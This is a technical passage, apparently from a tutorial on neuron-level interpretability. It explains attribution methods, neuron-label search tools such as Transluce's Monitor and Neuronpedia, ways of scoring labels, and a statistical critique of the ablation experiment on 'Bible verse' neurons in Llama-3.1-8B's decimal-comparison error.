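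The choice of *z* also matters. A neuron can raise a token's log-probability by promoting that token or by suppressing its competitors. Goodfire found this mixture confusing when it built its feature interface for Llama 3, so it used the token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability, minus the average logit of all tokens. A second problem is that the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability, so at 99% even a neuron that strongly promotes the token gets a small attribution. For the decimal question, the difference between the logits of "11" and "8" avoids this problem and measures the choice the investigator cares about. Arora and colleagues used this kind of difference for singular and plural verbs.

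A neuron has a separate activation at every token of the prompt, so the investigator must also decide whether and how to combine values across positions. Goodfire summed each feature's attributions over all positions and found this much more reliable than taking the largest attribution or showing each position separately.

### When the estimate fails

Measuring every effect exactly would require a separate run of the model for each neuron. On a 20-token question, Llama-3.1-8B's neurons have more than nine million activations. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that the gradient method estimates all the effects from one backward pass, which computes derivatives by working back from the output. One pass is enough because the method assumes that the output changes linearly with each neuron's activation.

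That assumption is reasonable for small changes, but setting a neuron to zero can be a large change. In the example above, the derivative of −0.3 might hold only until the activation had fallen from 2.0 to 1.0, with no further effect below that. Setting the neuron to zero would then raise *z* by 0.3, half the estimate. Underestimating the effect is worse for a search, because a neuron on a flat part of the curve has a derivative close to zero and drops out of the list, even though switching it off might change the answer.

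*AtP* (2024) identifies another way to miss an important component. A neuron can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. If the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% makes it −0.99 and the total 0.01, so the neuron appears only a tenth as important as it is.

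Researchers who have compared estimates with exact measurements report mixed results. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the two were fairly weakly correlated for connections between components, with an R² of 0.27, and that the estimates tended to be about twice the real effects. The method was still useful for finding the parts of a model involved in a task, which requires a reasonable ranking more than accurate values.

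Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of attribution patching's error to how later layers respond to a change, rather than to the component itself. For the five most important attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was about 20% of the range of true effects on two tasks and 53% on a test of factual recall. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked seventh in true importance but 27th by attribution, so an investigator who tested only the top 20 by attribution would have missed it.

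Zhang and Wang's results for neurons are more encouraging. Adding a term for the curve's bend greatly reduced the errors for attention heads, but reduced them by only 2–7% for neurons measured after their activation function, as in Monitor. They take this as consistent with a nearly straight-line relation. However, their error figures for Llama-3.1-8B cover only attention heads. The correction is of limited use for a short list of neurons, because it needs extra backward passes for each component, while switching one neuron off to see the result takes one forward pass.

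A better gradient helps at the earlier stage, when hundreds of thousands of neurons still need to be ranked. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which Transluce's researchers developed after Monitor. For each prompt, RelP treats the model's nonlinear operations as linear. For example, it holds fixed the attention weights and the factor by which SiLU scales its input. It then multiplies activation by derivative, as before. On the subject–verb test, RelP produced smaller and more faithful sets of neurons than integrated gradients, an older method that averages the derivative over several points between the baseline and the real value. It also needed only one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

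Using RelP still involves choices that affect the ranking. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used it to choose neurons for testing and blocked the paths that run through other MLPs. Blocking these paths underrates neurons that act through later neurons, while leaving them open can credit an early neuron and a later one with the same effect. The researchers saw no clearly unbiased option. They selected 1,024 candidate neurons, then tested them by intervention. A pool of that size is a sensible precaution when the order of the ranking is uncertain, even if a few neurons turn out to account for most of the effect.

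### Searching the labels by meaning

Both rankings start from a prompt. A label search starts from an idea, such as "Bible verses", and finds neurons whose labels have a similar meaning. An embedding model turns the query and every label into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(*p*, *q*) = (*p* · *q*) / (|*p*| |*q*|)

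Here *p* and *q* are the two lists, and |*p*| and |*q*| are their lengths as vectors. The value is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A search for "Bible verses" can therefore find a label such as "scriptural references", even though they share no words.

This search is useful once the investigator has a hypothesis and wants to find all the neurons that might be relevant to it, either to test them together or to see which were active on the failing prompts. It is a poor way to form the hypothesis. Someone who searches for "decimal numbers" because the question is about decimals will find decimal neurons, and may never think to search for the Bible.

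A label search can also miss the unit that matters most. In both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's cases, the same feature ranked first by attribution. GPT-5 described it, based on the texts that activated it most, as long-form political argumentation and emotionally charged public commentary. Steering with it made the model provocative and aggressive, often with violent rhetoric. It also produced each of the two bad behaviours more strongly than any other feature in either list. A search for "endorses the user's mistaken beliefs" would probably not have returned it.

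### Transluce's Monitor

Monitor, released in October 2024, combines the three searches in a chat window. The user can see which neurons were active, search their labels, change their values, and ask which neurons contributed most to a particular token of the reply. Choi and colleagues said a main reason for writing the labels was to allow this kind of querying and steering in ordinary language.

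A ranked list of neurons is hard to read even with labels. Many of the top neurons respond to punctuation, grammar or the chat format, and several may have nearly the same label in different words. Monitor first uses a relevance filter to remove neurons whose labels seem unlikely to help the user. Then a component that Transluce calls the AI linter groups the remaining neurons by the similarity of their label embeddings, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.6, and shows only groups of at least three neurons.

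Grouping the neurons makes an unexpected theme much easier to notice. Someone scanning a list might overlook one neuron labelled with Bible verses among many labelled with numbers, but they are more likely to notice a whole group of them. This is how Transluce came to suspect the neurons for verses and dates in the decimal case, and switching those neurons off improved the model's answers.

Because a group must contain at least three neurons with similar labels, a single neuron with a large effect will not appear in any group, however high its attribution. Several neurons that act together but have dissimilar labels will also be left out. For example, the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found behind the choice of a vowel-initial word after "an" would form a group only if their labels happened to be similar. An investigator should therefore also read the top of the ungrouped list.

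Transluce published the code for Monitor and the labelling pipeline under the permissive MIT licence, so people can use the system without a hosted demonstration. Transluce (2024) gives instructions for running it locally, which requires access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. A software directory recorded the latest change to the code on 10 November 2024, but it last checked the code that day, so it doesn't show whether the code was maintained afterwards. Anyone installing the system now may have to update the software it relies on.

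### Neuronpedia and newer interfaces

Neuronpedia, which was still running in late 2026, is the easiest place to try these searches without installing anything. Its label search, "Search Explanations", finds labels by meaning among more than 50 million features and vectors, and users can restrict it to one model or collection. "Search via Inference" runs a text through the model and ranks the features it activates. According to Neuronpedia's documentation, users can select particular tokens and sort features by their total activation on those tokens, or limit the results to certain layers. In the documentation's example, selecting the words "Great Expectations" in a sentence about the Dickens novel brings up a feature that fires on "Great".

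Another tool, "TopK Search by Token", lists the top features for each token. By default it sorts them by the number of tokens on which they fire, which helps find the general subject of a passage. In a demonstration with a text about Magna Carta, the top feature concerned historical references and fired on 14 tokens. The default works less well for the decimal question, where the decisive feature might fire only on "11". Sorting by maximum activation, or looking at that token alone, would be a better start.

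The tool also hides features that fire too often, which mostly add noise. The cut-off is adjustable, and one page for a Gemma 2 model shows it at 0.75%. In *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (2025), Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, describes looking for a feature that fired on words beginning with "z". He raised the limit before searching because a feature that covers all such words should fire more often than one for "zebra". The feature he found fired on all 427 z-words in a Scrabble list. A stricter limit could have hidden this general feature and left only the specific ones.

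Unlike Monitor's search, TopK Search covers only one source at a time, usually a single layer, so it can't rank features across the whole model. Neuronpedia's inference searches also rank features by activation, not by their effect on a chosen token. To trace effects, users need its separate circuit tracer, which draws attribution graphs of how features influence one another and the output. Not every collection supports every search. Inference was unavailable on Neuronpedia's page for EleutherAI's features, *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B*, so users could search only the labels. Neuronpedia offers both kinds of search for OpenMOSS's features for the same model.

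Goodfire's deprecated interface for Llama 3 was closer to Monitor, since it ranked features by attribution and let users change them. Newer tools mostly take other approaches. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists one that translates a model's activations directly into English and another, the Jacobian lens, that shows which concepts a model is representing at each token. Neither searches a list of neuron labels, but both could suggest what to search for in one.

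### How the search itself can mislead

Monitor's label search returns the 500 nearest labels, whatever the query. If only 40 neurons have labels related to a concept, the other 460 results will be unrelated to it, and an intervention on all 500 will mostly change unrelated neurons. For a common concept, the limit is too low. A keyword search for Bible-related terms finds about 3,990 of the database's 917,504 labels, so a set of 500 covers at most about an eighth of them. The investigator should check where the results stop fitting the query, and should describe any later test as concerning "the 500 nearest labels" rather than "the Bible neurons".

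The number of Bible-related labels, about 0.43% of the database, also affects how surprising a Bible group is. If 1,000 neurons had labels drawn at random, about four would concern the Bible, enough for a group of three if their wording was similar. In a list of 100, three or more would appear only about 1% of the time. But many other themes could form a group, and if the investigator would have found any of them interesting, the probability of finding some interesting group by chance is higher. A simple check is to run the same search on the questions the model answers correctly. If the Bible group is just as prominent there, it probably reflects something all the questions share, such as digits on either side of a punctuation mark.

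Filters can also remove the neuron that matters. A relevance filter might drop a neuron labelled "numbers after a full stop" because the label seems too ordinary, although that neuron could be the one that makes the model compare 11 with 8. The removed neurons are worth at least a brief check, starting with those that have the highest attributions.

A coherent group of neurons is persuasive partly because its labels suggest a cause. The model was trained on many Bible verses, so the labels seem to explain the error. Software versions would explain it equally well, as would a general tendency to treat the digits after a point as a whole number. The investigator can write down these rival explanations before testing anything, search for neurons that fit each one, and keep them all as candidates. A few high-attribution neurons with no obvious theme also belong on the list, since their labels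 may not capture what they do.

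## Checking whether the labels hold for the inputs at hand

Suppose the search has produced 30 candidate neurons for the decimal error, and several have labels about Bible verses. Transluce's explainer wrote those labels from excerpts of web pages and chats, but the error occurs on a short question about two numbers. Before claiming that the model reads the numbers as verses, an investigator needs to know what these neurons respond to in that question.

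Researchers sometimes skip this step. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons Transluce's tools listed for 54 moral prompts and found that about 5% had labels about ethics. They acknowledge that they did not verify individual labels on those prompts, so some of the neurons in that 5% may have been responding to something else in the prompts, such as the mention of people in danger.

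### Precision and recall of a label

A label can be read as both an observational claim about which texts activate the neuron and a causal claim about what the model uses the neuron for. Huang, Geiger and colleagues made both claims testable in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treat a label as standing for a set of texts. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "the year before 2002" and infinitely many others. The observational claim is that the neuron's activation is above zero on every text in the set and on no text outside it. Because the set is infinite, a test has to use a finite sample of it, along with some texts outside it, such as "pizza" or "$5.75".

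Two ratios measure how far this is true:

precision = (texts that fit the label and fire the neuron) / (texts that fit the label)

recall = (texts that fit the label and fire the neuron) / (texts that fire the neuron)

Precision is low when the label is too broad, and recall is low when the label leaves out things that fire the neuron. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. If a neuron labeled "Bible verses" fires on a question about decimals, that lowers the label's recall.

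Testing a label requires first deciding what it means, and the wording often makes that difficult. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL contain "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover pizza toppings or all Italian food. It is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks.

### How OpenAI's labels did

Huang and colleagues counted roughly 1,700 OpenAI labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8 and tested 300 of them, chosen at random. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each passage fitted the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

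Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. About a third of the texts that matched a neuron's label did not activate it, and about half of the texts that did activate it fell outside the label. The tested labels were among the best-scoring 0.6% of OpenAI's labels, and within this group a higher simulation score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). The labels still contained information, since labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. The test is strict, because it counts a neuron as active at any value above zero.

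One neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired for "Google" and "Facebook" when the word "on" came before them, and it failed to fire for days of the week without "on". A better label would have mentioned the preposition. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to big changes as to small ones. The researchers read through 100 labels with recall errors and found at least six where the neuron also responded to the opposite of what the label described. In most of the other cases, the additional texts shared a theme unrelated to the label.

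A search tool usually returns a group of neurons with similar labels, so the researchers also tested groups. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations with weights learned from examples, to recognise the texts that fitted a label. With one neuron, the probe's F1 was 0.60 for the labelled neuron and 0.29 for a random one, but with 16 neurons the gap shrank to 0.73 for those with the most similar labels and 0.69 for random ones. A probe can learn to detect almost anything from a large enough group of neurons, so an investigator who finds that a group of "Bible" neurons detects Bible verses should check how well a random group of the same size does.

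### A half-wrong label with a perfect score

High simulation scores can coexist with mediocre precision because of the way scorers choose their texts. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, so its precision is 0.50. OpenAI scored each label on five excerpts that fired the neuron strongly and five random ones. The strong excerpts all contain "2000", so only a random excerpt containing "2001" is likely to expose the error. If a fraction *n* of all excerpts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five does is

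1 − (1 − *n*)⁵ ≈ 5*n*

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the probability that at least one of five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the half-wrong label can get a perfect score. Transluce also used five random excerpts per label, so the same calculation applies to its database.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines how well different ways of scoring labels detect such errors. Its first example is a neuron that fires on pictures of pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table gives the precision, recall and F1 score of four possible labels.

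| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

Precision alone cannot distinguish the label "pet" from the narrower "dog" and "cat", and recall alone cannot distinguish it from the broader "animal". People browsing a database usually look only at a neuron's strongest examples and ask whether the label fits them, which measures only recall.

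The researchers turned this example into two tests for scoring methods. In the missing-labels test, they start with the correct record of which inputs contain the concept and randomly delete half of the positive entries, to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add as many false positive entries as there are true ones, to imitate a label that is too broad. The score should drop in both cases, and a method passes if its score drops more than 90% of the time. The researchers applied the tests to neurons in image and language models and to idealised neurons that match a concept exactly.

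Only five of the 18 methods clearly passed both tests: F1, intersection over union (a close relative of F1), cosine similarity, ordinary correlation, and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Precision failed the missing-labels test, recall failed the extra-labels test, and accuracy failed both. Correlation also failed the extra-labels test when the researchers calculated it on a mixture of top and random inputs, as OpenAI and Transluce do. On real neurons, the ordinary correlation score dropped in 99.9% of the extra-labels cases, while the score calculated on top and random inputs dropped in only 60%.

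Most of the failures arise because neurons fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on one text in 1,000 and an overly broad label covers that text and one other. The label's precision is 0.5, but its accuracy is 99.9%, because it is right about the 998 texts that neither contain the concept nor fire the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scoring methods on neurons whose correct label was known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, and measured how consistently the correct labels scored above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0, ordinary correlation scored 0.88, and correlation on top-activating and random inputs scored 0.66.

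They did not test Transluce's scores. Their mixture was half top inputs and half random ones, whereas four-fifths of Transluce's excerpts are top ones. There is little reason to think Transluce's mixture is better at detecting labels that are too broad. A high score in the database is therefore evidence that the label fits the neuron's strongest firings, but an investigator should test separately whether the label is too broad.

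### Testing whether the model uses the concept

Testing the causal claim requires an experiment that changes the neuron's activation. Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, which replace a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. Suppose the model correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter runs it on "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's activation, and then runs the first prompt again with that activation substituted. If the neuron encodes the year that the model uses for this task, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not encode the year in a way that affects the answer.

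The score is the percentage of prompt pairs whose answer changes as expected. The researchers used 256 pairs per task and chose tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as converting miles to kilometres, naming a country's capital and putting a verb in the past tense. The concepts they tested, including numbers, verbs, locations and names, cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels, or 27%.

They compared three ways of choosing which neurons in a layer to swap. The first used the labels, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The second chose neurons at random. The third measured activations and chose neurons that were high on words expressing the concept and low on the other words in the test prompts. On most tasks, swapping the neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as swapping random ones. Labels for numbers did better than random, but measured activation was by far the best method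 on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for about 80% of the effect.

The activation method had an advantage because it used the same prompts the researchers then tested it on, while the labels came from general text. Someone debugging a model has the same advantage, because they can measure activations on the failing prompts. Those activations are likely to be a better guide than the labels for choosing which neurons to test.

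The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected. They concluded that individual neurons are probably the wrong unit for studying causes. But a negative result for one neuron does not refute its label, because other neurons may carry the same information. The labels can also hide differences in function that could be decisive for the decimal error. For example, two neurons may both have the label "numerical values" while one detects that a number is present and the other, in a later layer, compares two numbers.

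All these figures are for GPT-2 XL's labels and cannot be carried over to Llama.

### A retest of the Llama labels

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to an independent test of Transluce's labels in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They sampled 80 neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2,560 in all. For each label, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five neutral ones. The label passed if the neuron's peak activation was higher, on average, for the sentences meant to activate it than for the neutral ones.

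Transluce generates many candidate labels for each neuron and selects one. The selected labels passed for 89.8% of the neurons, compared with 85.6% for labels that the researchers wrote from the same exemplars without this process. The selection process therefore helped, though by less than one might expect from the large differences between candidate labels.

This test is much easier to pass than the one for GPT-2 XL. If a neuron's peak activations are 6, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on the sentences that should activate it and 1 on each neutral sentence, the averages are 1.2 and 1.0, so the label passes even though four of the five sentences failed to activate the neuron. A label unrelated to its neuron would pass about half the time. If 80% of the labels were informative and always passed, and the other 20% were useless, the expected pass rate would be 90%, almost exactly the observed rate. The true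 share of useless labels may well be lower, since informative labels can also fail.

The test also cannot detect what a label leaves out, because all the sentences are generated from the label. Oikarinen and colleagues describe this as a general limitation of evaluations that generate their own inputs. Such evaluations favour labels that are too narrow, so ordinary text should be checked as well. A 90% pass rate is good evidence that most of Transluce's labels name something that activates the neuron. But it doesn't show that a neuron labelled "Bible" is responding to anything biblical when it activates on a question about decimals.

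### Labels for neurons with several meanings

A single label will have low recall if its neuron is polysemantic, so some researchers have tried giving each neuron several labels. In *NeuronScope*, GPT-4o first writes a deliberately broad description from the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. GPT-4o then splits the description into separate conditions, and a clustering program groups those with similar meanings. For each group, GPT-4o rewrites a representative label up to five times, using the simulation scores of earlier versions as feedback.

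The researchers applied this method to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, depending on the layer, compared with two to three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The rewriting raised the average simulation score for Llama by about 0.05 in each layer, to between 0.39 and 0.52. The only baseline for these scores was their own method without the rewriting. They printed some of their labels beside labels from Transluce's method but did not score the two sets against each other.

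One of those examples suggests the method may count too many meanings. A neuron in layer 5 had a single label for certain American towns, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, mostly in texts that also mentioned a university. *NeuronScope* replaced it with three labels, one for the word "Rolla", one for towns known for an institution or event, and one for any town in the world. These could easily be narrower and broader descriptions of the same thing, so an average of five labels per neuron does not refute Cammarata's estimate that most neurons have one main meaning. The neurons that fire most often may also be unusually varied.

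*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf et al., 2025) describes a method that gives each neuron five labels. PRISM samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five groups by similarity of meaning, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro label each group. If the five labels are nearly the same, the neuron probably has one meaning. OpenAI had marked one late-layer neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

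To test a label, the researchers generated texts that fitted it and calculated how often one of these texts activated the neuron more strongly than a random text did. A useless label scores about 0.5. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best of the five labels averaged 0.71, and all five together averaged 0.52. The best single-label method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which is not Transluce's, scored 0.55.

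The 0.71 is less impressive than it looks, because PRISM gets five attempts. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons five labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of the five still averaged 0.65, compared with 0.85 for the right labels. They did not report this check for Llama. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this scoring method, among others, cannot detect missing concepts. That matters less for a label meant to cover only one of a neuron's meanings, but it leaves open whether the five labels together cover everything that activates the neuron.

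*DUNE* (2026) divides a neuron into subunits that can each have a label. One neuron in layer 16 of a Gemma model has 24 subunits. Methods like this are most useful to someone debugging a model as a source of alternative hypotheses. If one of these labels fits the question the model got wrong better than the database's label does, it is worth testing.

### Strong firings and the failing prompt

Even an accurate label with a high score may describe the wrong part of a neuron's activation range. Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with high attributions often fire below the level their labels describe.

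A neuron can have a high attribution even when its activation is low, because attribution is the activation multiplied by the derivative. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.5 has an attribution of 1.0, so it ranks above one with an activation of 9 and a derivative of 0.1, which has an attribution of 0.9. The first neuron is more important to the answer, but its label describes texts on which its activation is perhaps four or five times higher.

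The texts that activate a neuron weakly can be completely different in kind from those that activate it most strongly. The invented figures below are for a "Bible verses" neuron and a million excerpts.

| Type of excerpt | Total | Peak activation above 8 | Peak activation between 1.5 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible references | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Everything else | 999,000 | 1 | 19,980 |

Of the 101 excerpts with an activation above 8, 100 are Bible references, so an explainer that reads the top 20 will correctly call this a Bible neuron. But if the activation on the decimal question is 2, the last column applies, and only 200 of its 20,180 excerpts, or about 1%, are Bible references. The others might be prices, times and section numbers. The share is this small because Bible references are rare, even though each is still ten times as likely as another excerpt to produce an activation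 in this range.

The "bible" neurons that Choi and colleagues found active on text with no biblical content could be of this kind. Choi and colleagues suggest that this may be due to superposition, with the neurons firing as part of another concept's pattern. Alternatively, the model may be weakly interpreting the numbers as biblical references. The neurons would activate the same way on the decimal question in either case, so we can't tell from their label which explanation is right.

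Monitor's normalised activations help to identify the labels most at risk of not fitting the input. If a neuron's value is far below 1, say 0.2, its label is based on much stronger activations than the current one, and an investigator should treat the label as a guess.

### Checking one suspect neuron

The following check takes one neuron at a time, so it suits a shortlist of perhaps a dozen. The investigator starts with the exemplar set for the right polarity, because exemplars are more informative than the label. The investigator notes which token the neuron fires on and what comes before it, since a neuron cannot respond to later text. The "days of the week" neuron shows why the preceding words matter. The investigator then writes down every description that fits the exemplars. For the suspect neuron, these might be Bible verses, any two numbers separated by a punctuation mark, and numbers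 in a formal citation.

Next, the investigator records the neuron's activation at each token of the failing questions and of their matched, correctly answered versions, to see where it fires and over what range. If it fires on the "11" of "9.11" with activations between 1.5 and 2.5, then 1.5 is a sensible threshold for the rest of the check. Zero would be a poor threshold for a Llama neuron, because its activation is almost never exactly zero and can be meaningful whether positive or negative.

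The investigator then writes new texts on which the competing descriptions disagree, changing as little as possible from one to the next:

| New text | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Read Psalm 9:11 aloud. | A Bible verse with the same digits |
| The psalm praises God for his justice. | Biblical content without a number |
| The train leaves at 9:11. | The same digits and colon in a time |
| Please install version 9.11. | The same digits and full stop in a software version |
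| The rod is 9.11 metres long. | The same digits as an ordinary decimal |
| Which is larger, 4.6 or 4.13? | A new comparison of the same kind |

A neuron matches its label if it passes the threshold on the psalm reference but not on the time, the version or the rod. If it passes on every text with digits after a punctuation mark, the label doesn't describe it accurately, even though its strongest activations may all be on Bible verses. Each type of text needs several examples with different numbers, because a neuron might respond specifically to "9.11", for instance through its association with the date. The texts should also start with the standard opening of a Llama chat, as Transluce's exemplars did, so that differences in format don't cause differences in activation.

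Invented texts test only the descriptions the investigator has thought of. To find others, the investigator runs the model on a large sample of ordinary text, saves the neuron's activations, and randomly draws perhaps 100 excerpts in which the neuron's activation peaks between 1.5 and 2.5. The sample should include material like the failing prompts, such as arithmetic questions from chats, because the texts found to activate a neuron depend on the collection searched. The investigator gives half of these excerpts to an explainer to get a new label and keeps the other half to test it. Transluce's pipeline can do the labelling, since Choi and colleagues say it is easy to adapt to lower activations. Asking for several labels is useful. Feldhus and Kopf point out that the same prompt can produce different descriptions and that the choice of explainer also affects them.

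The investigator can then compare the old and new labels by precision and recall. Suppose the old label is "Bible verses" and the neuron passes the threshold on 12 of 20 texts that fit it, for a precision of 0.60. Only two of the 50 held-back excerpts are Bible verses, so recall is 0.04 and F1 is about 0.08. The new label is "digits that follow a full stop, colon or slash". The neuron passes the threshold on 16 of 20 texts that fit it, and 35 of the 50 excerpts fit, so precision is 0.80, recall is 0.70 and F1 is about 0.75. The new label is the better description for this failure, regardless of how the database describes the neuron's strongest firings.

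If no label fits a neuron's excerpts in this range, the neuron should stay on the list without one, because its contribution to the wrong answer doesn't depend on whether anyone can describe it. A bad label does change the explanation, though. For example, if most of the suspected "Bible" neurons turn out to respond to digits after punctuation, the investigator has lost the evidence for a biblical reading but may have found neurons involved in treating 11 as a whole number.

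If the original labels do hold in the relevant range, an interchange intervention can test whether the neurons carry a verse reading. The investigator takes a decimal question that the model answers correctly and a version that asks which of the two Bible verses comes later, then copies the group's activations on the numbers from the verse question into the decimal question. If the neurons carry a verse reading, the model should favour "11" over "8" more than it did before, and more than it does after the same swap with a random group of equal size. The numbers need to be in matching positions in the two questions so that each activation moves to the corresponding token. The swap should include the whole group, since Huang and colleagues never found a single neuron that was enough on its own.

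## Switching neurons off: the decimal comparison test

Transluce tested its suspicion about Bible verses by switching the neurons off and asking the model to compare decimals again. It presented its October 2024 write-up of Monitor as a technical demonstration, without the detailed ablations and controls it would expect of a full research report, so the headline number needs a closer look.

### What Transluce did

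Monitor had grouped the neurons behind the wrong answer by their labels. One group concerned the September 11 attacks, which Americans write as 9/11, another concerned gravity, whose acceleration is about 9.8 metres per second squared, and a third concerned Bible verses. Reading the numbers as dates or verses would put 9.11 after 9.8, but an association with gravity would not, and the gravity neurons may simply have been responding to the number 9.8.

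Transluce also followed up a lead about climbing, but it failed. That lead was plausible too, because American climbing grades rank a 5.11 route as harder than a 5.8. A plausible explanation of why a concept might cause an error is therefore not enough to show that it does.

To measure the effect, Transluce built 320 pairs of decimals and asked the model about each pair in four ways, for 1,280 questions in all. It then set 500 neurons, about 0.1% of the model's total, to zero and counted the correct answers.

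| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Neurons for Bible verses | 76% |
| Neurons for three concepts combined | 79% |

The text of the write-up gives 77% for the combined set, so one of the two figures must be wrong. This discrepancy doesn't affect the Bible result. Switching off the Bible neurons corrected a net total of about 270 of the 1,280 answers, nearly half of the errors, but the model still got about 300 wrong.

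The model initially scored 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing at random. Always choosing the number with more digits would score 0%, because the number with one decimal digit is the larger in every question. The model therefore wasn't applying that mistaken rule throughout. The average doesn't show whether it was consistently right on some pairs and consistently wrong on others, or inconsistent on all of them.

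The trouble does seem to lie more with decimals than with comparing numbers in general. In Levy and Geva's *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), the slightly older Llama 3 8B compared pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit. It picked the larger number 92% to 97% of the time, depending on which digit differed.

### Whether the gain could be chance

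Four versions of the same question are not four independent tests, since a model that gets one wrong will often get the others wrong too. A cautious calculation counts only the 320 pairs. The standard error of the difference between two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* questions, is

SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

With *p*₁ = 0.55, *p*₂ = 0.76 and *n* = 320, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 percentage points. The gain of 21 points is 5.7 times as large, and chance alone would almost never produce a gain of that size.

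The formula treats the two runs as independent, although both used the same questions. This usually overstates the standard error, but not always. In the worst case, the intervention corrected every wrong answer (45% of the total) and made another 24% of the total wrong. The standard error would then be 4.5 points, and the gain would still be 4.7 times the standard error. The pairs may also be similar to one another, because several can share a number such as 9.8. Even if they were equivalent to only 39 independent questions, the gain would be about two standard errors by the first formula.

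The extra gain from combining three concepts is 3 points according to the table and 1 point according to the text. With 320 independent pairs, the standard error of that difference is about 3.3 points, so the data give little reason to think that the additional neurons helped.

### Weaknesses in the design

Since sampling error can't explain the Bible result, the remaining doubts are about how Transluce set up the test. It found the concepts on questions it also used for scoring. Reporting the best of many concepts overstates its effect, because the best one has usually had some luck. If 20 sets of neurons had no real effect, the best would still beat the average by about 5 points on 320 independent questions. The gain was 21 points, so selection probably accounts for only part of it. The Bible neurons may also matter only for these particular questions, not for decimal comparisons generally.

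The combined set could contain up to 1,500 different neurons from its three lists of 500, and Transluce reported no random set of that size for comparison. Zeroing 500 random neurons changed very little, so zeroing 1,500 random neurons might not do much either, but nobody has shown this.

The choice of questions is more troubling, because the shorter number is always the right answer. A model that always picked the shorter number would score 100%, so an intervention that only made the model favour shorter decimals would raise the score without improving its grasp of decimals. This objection is an inference from the published design, and no experiment has yet confirmed it or ruled it out.

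Zeroing the Bible neurons might have stopped the model from treating the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, as in a verse number, or it might have biased the model toward shorter numbers. Adding other kinds of questions would help to distinguish these explanations, which the table compares.

| Question | Correct answer | If the model stops reading the digits as a whole number | If the model gains a preference for shorter numbers |
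|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 or 9.11 | 9.8 | More support for 9.8 | More support for 9.8 |
| 9.1 or 9.85 | 9.85 | Less support for 9.85, but it should still win | Less support for 9.85, and more errors as the preference grows |
| 9.8 or 9.05 | 9.8 | Less support for 9.8, but it should still win | More support for 9.8 |

Transluce's questions are all of the first kind, where the predictions agree. The second kind, such as 9.1 against 9.85, shows whether the model has become better at comparing decimals overall. If accuracy on these questions falls as much as it rises on the first kind, the intervention has only replaced one set of errors with another. The third kind distinguishes the two possibilities more clearly, because the model's probabilities should move in opposite directions depending on which is true. Reading ".8" and ".05" as 8 and 5 happens to favour the correct answer, so removing that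 reading should make the model slightly less sure of it.

### What value to set, and where

"Switching a neuron off" can mean several things, and the choice can change the result. Replacing the activations *a* of a group of neurons with new values *b* changes the residual stream *x* to

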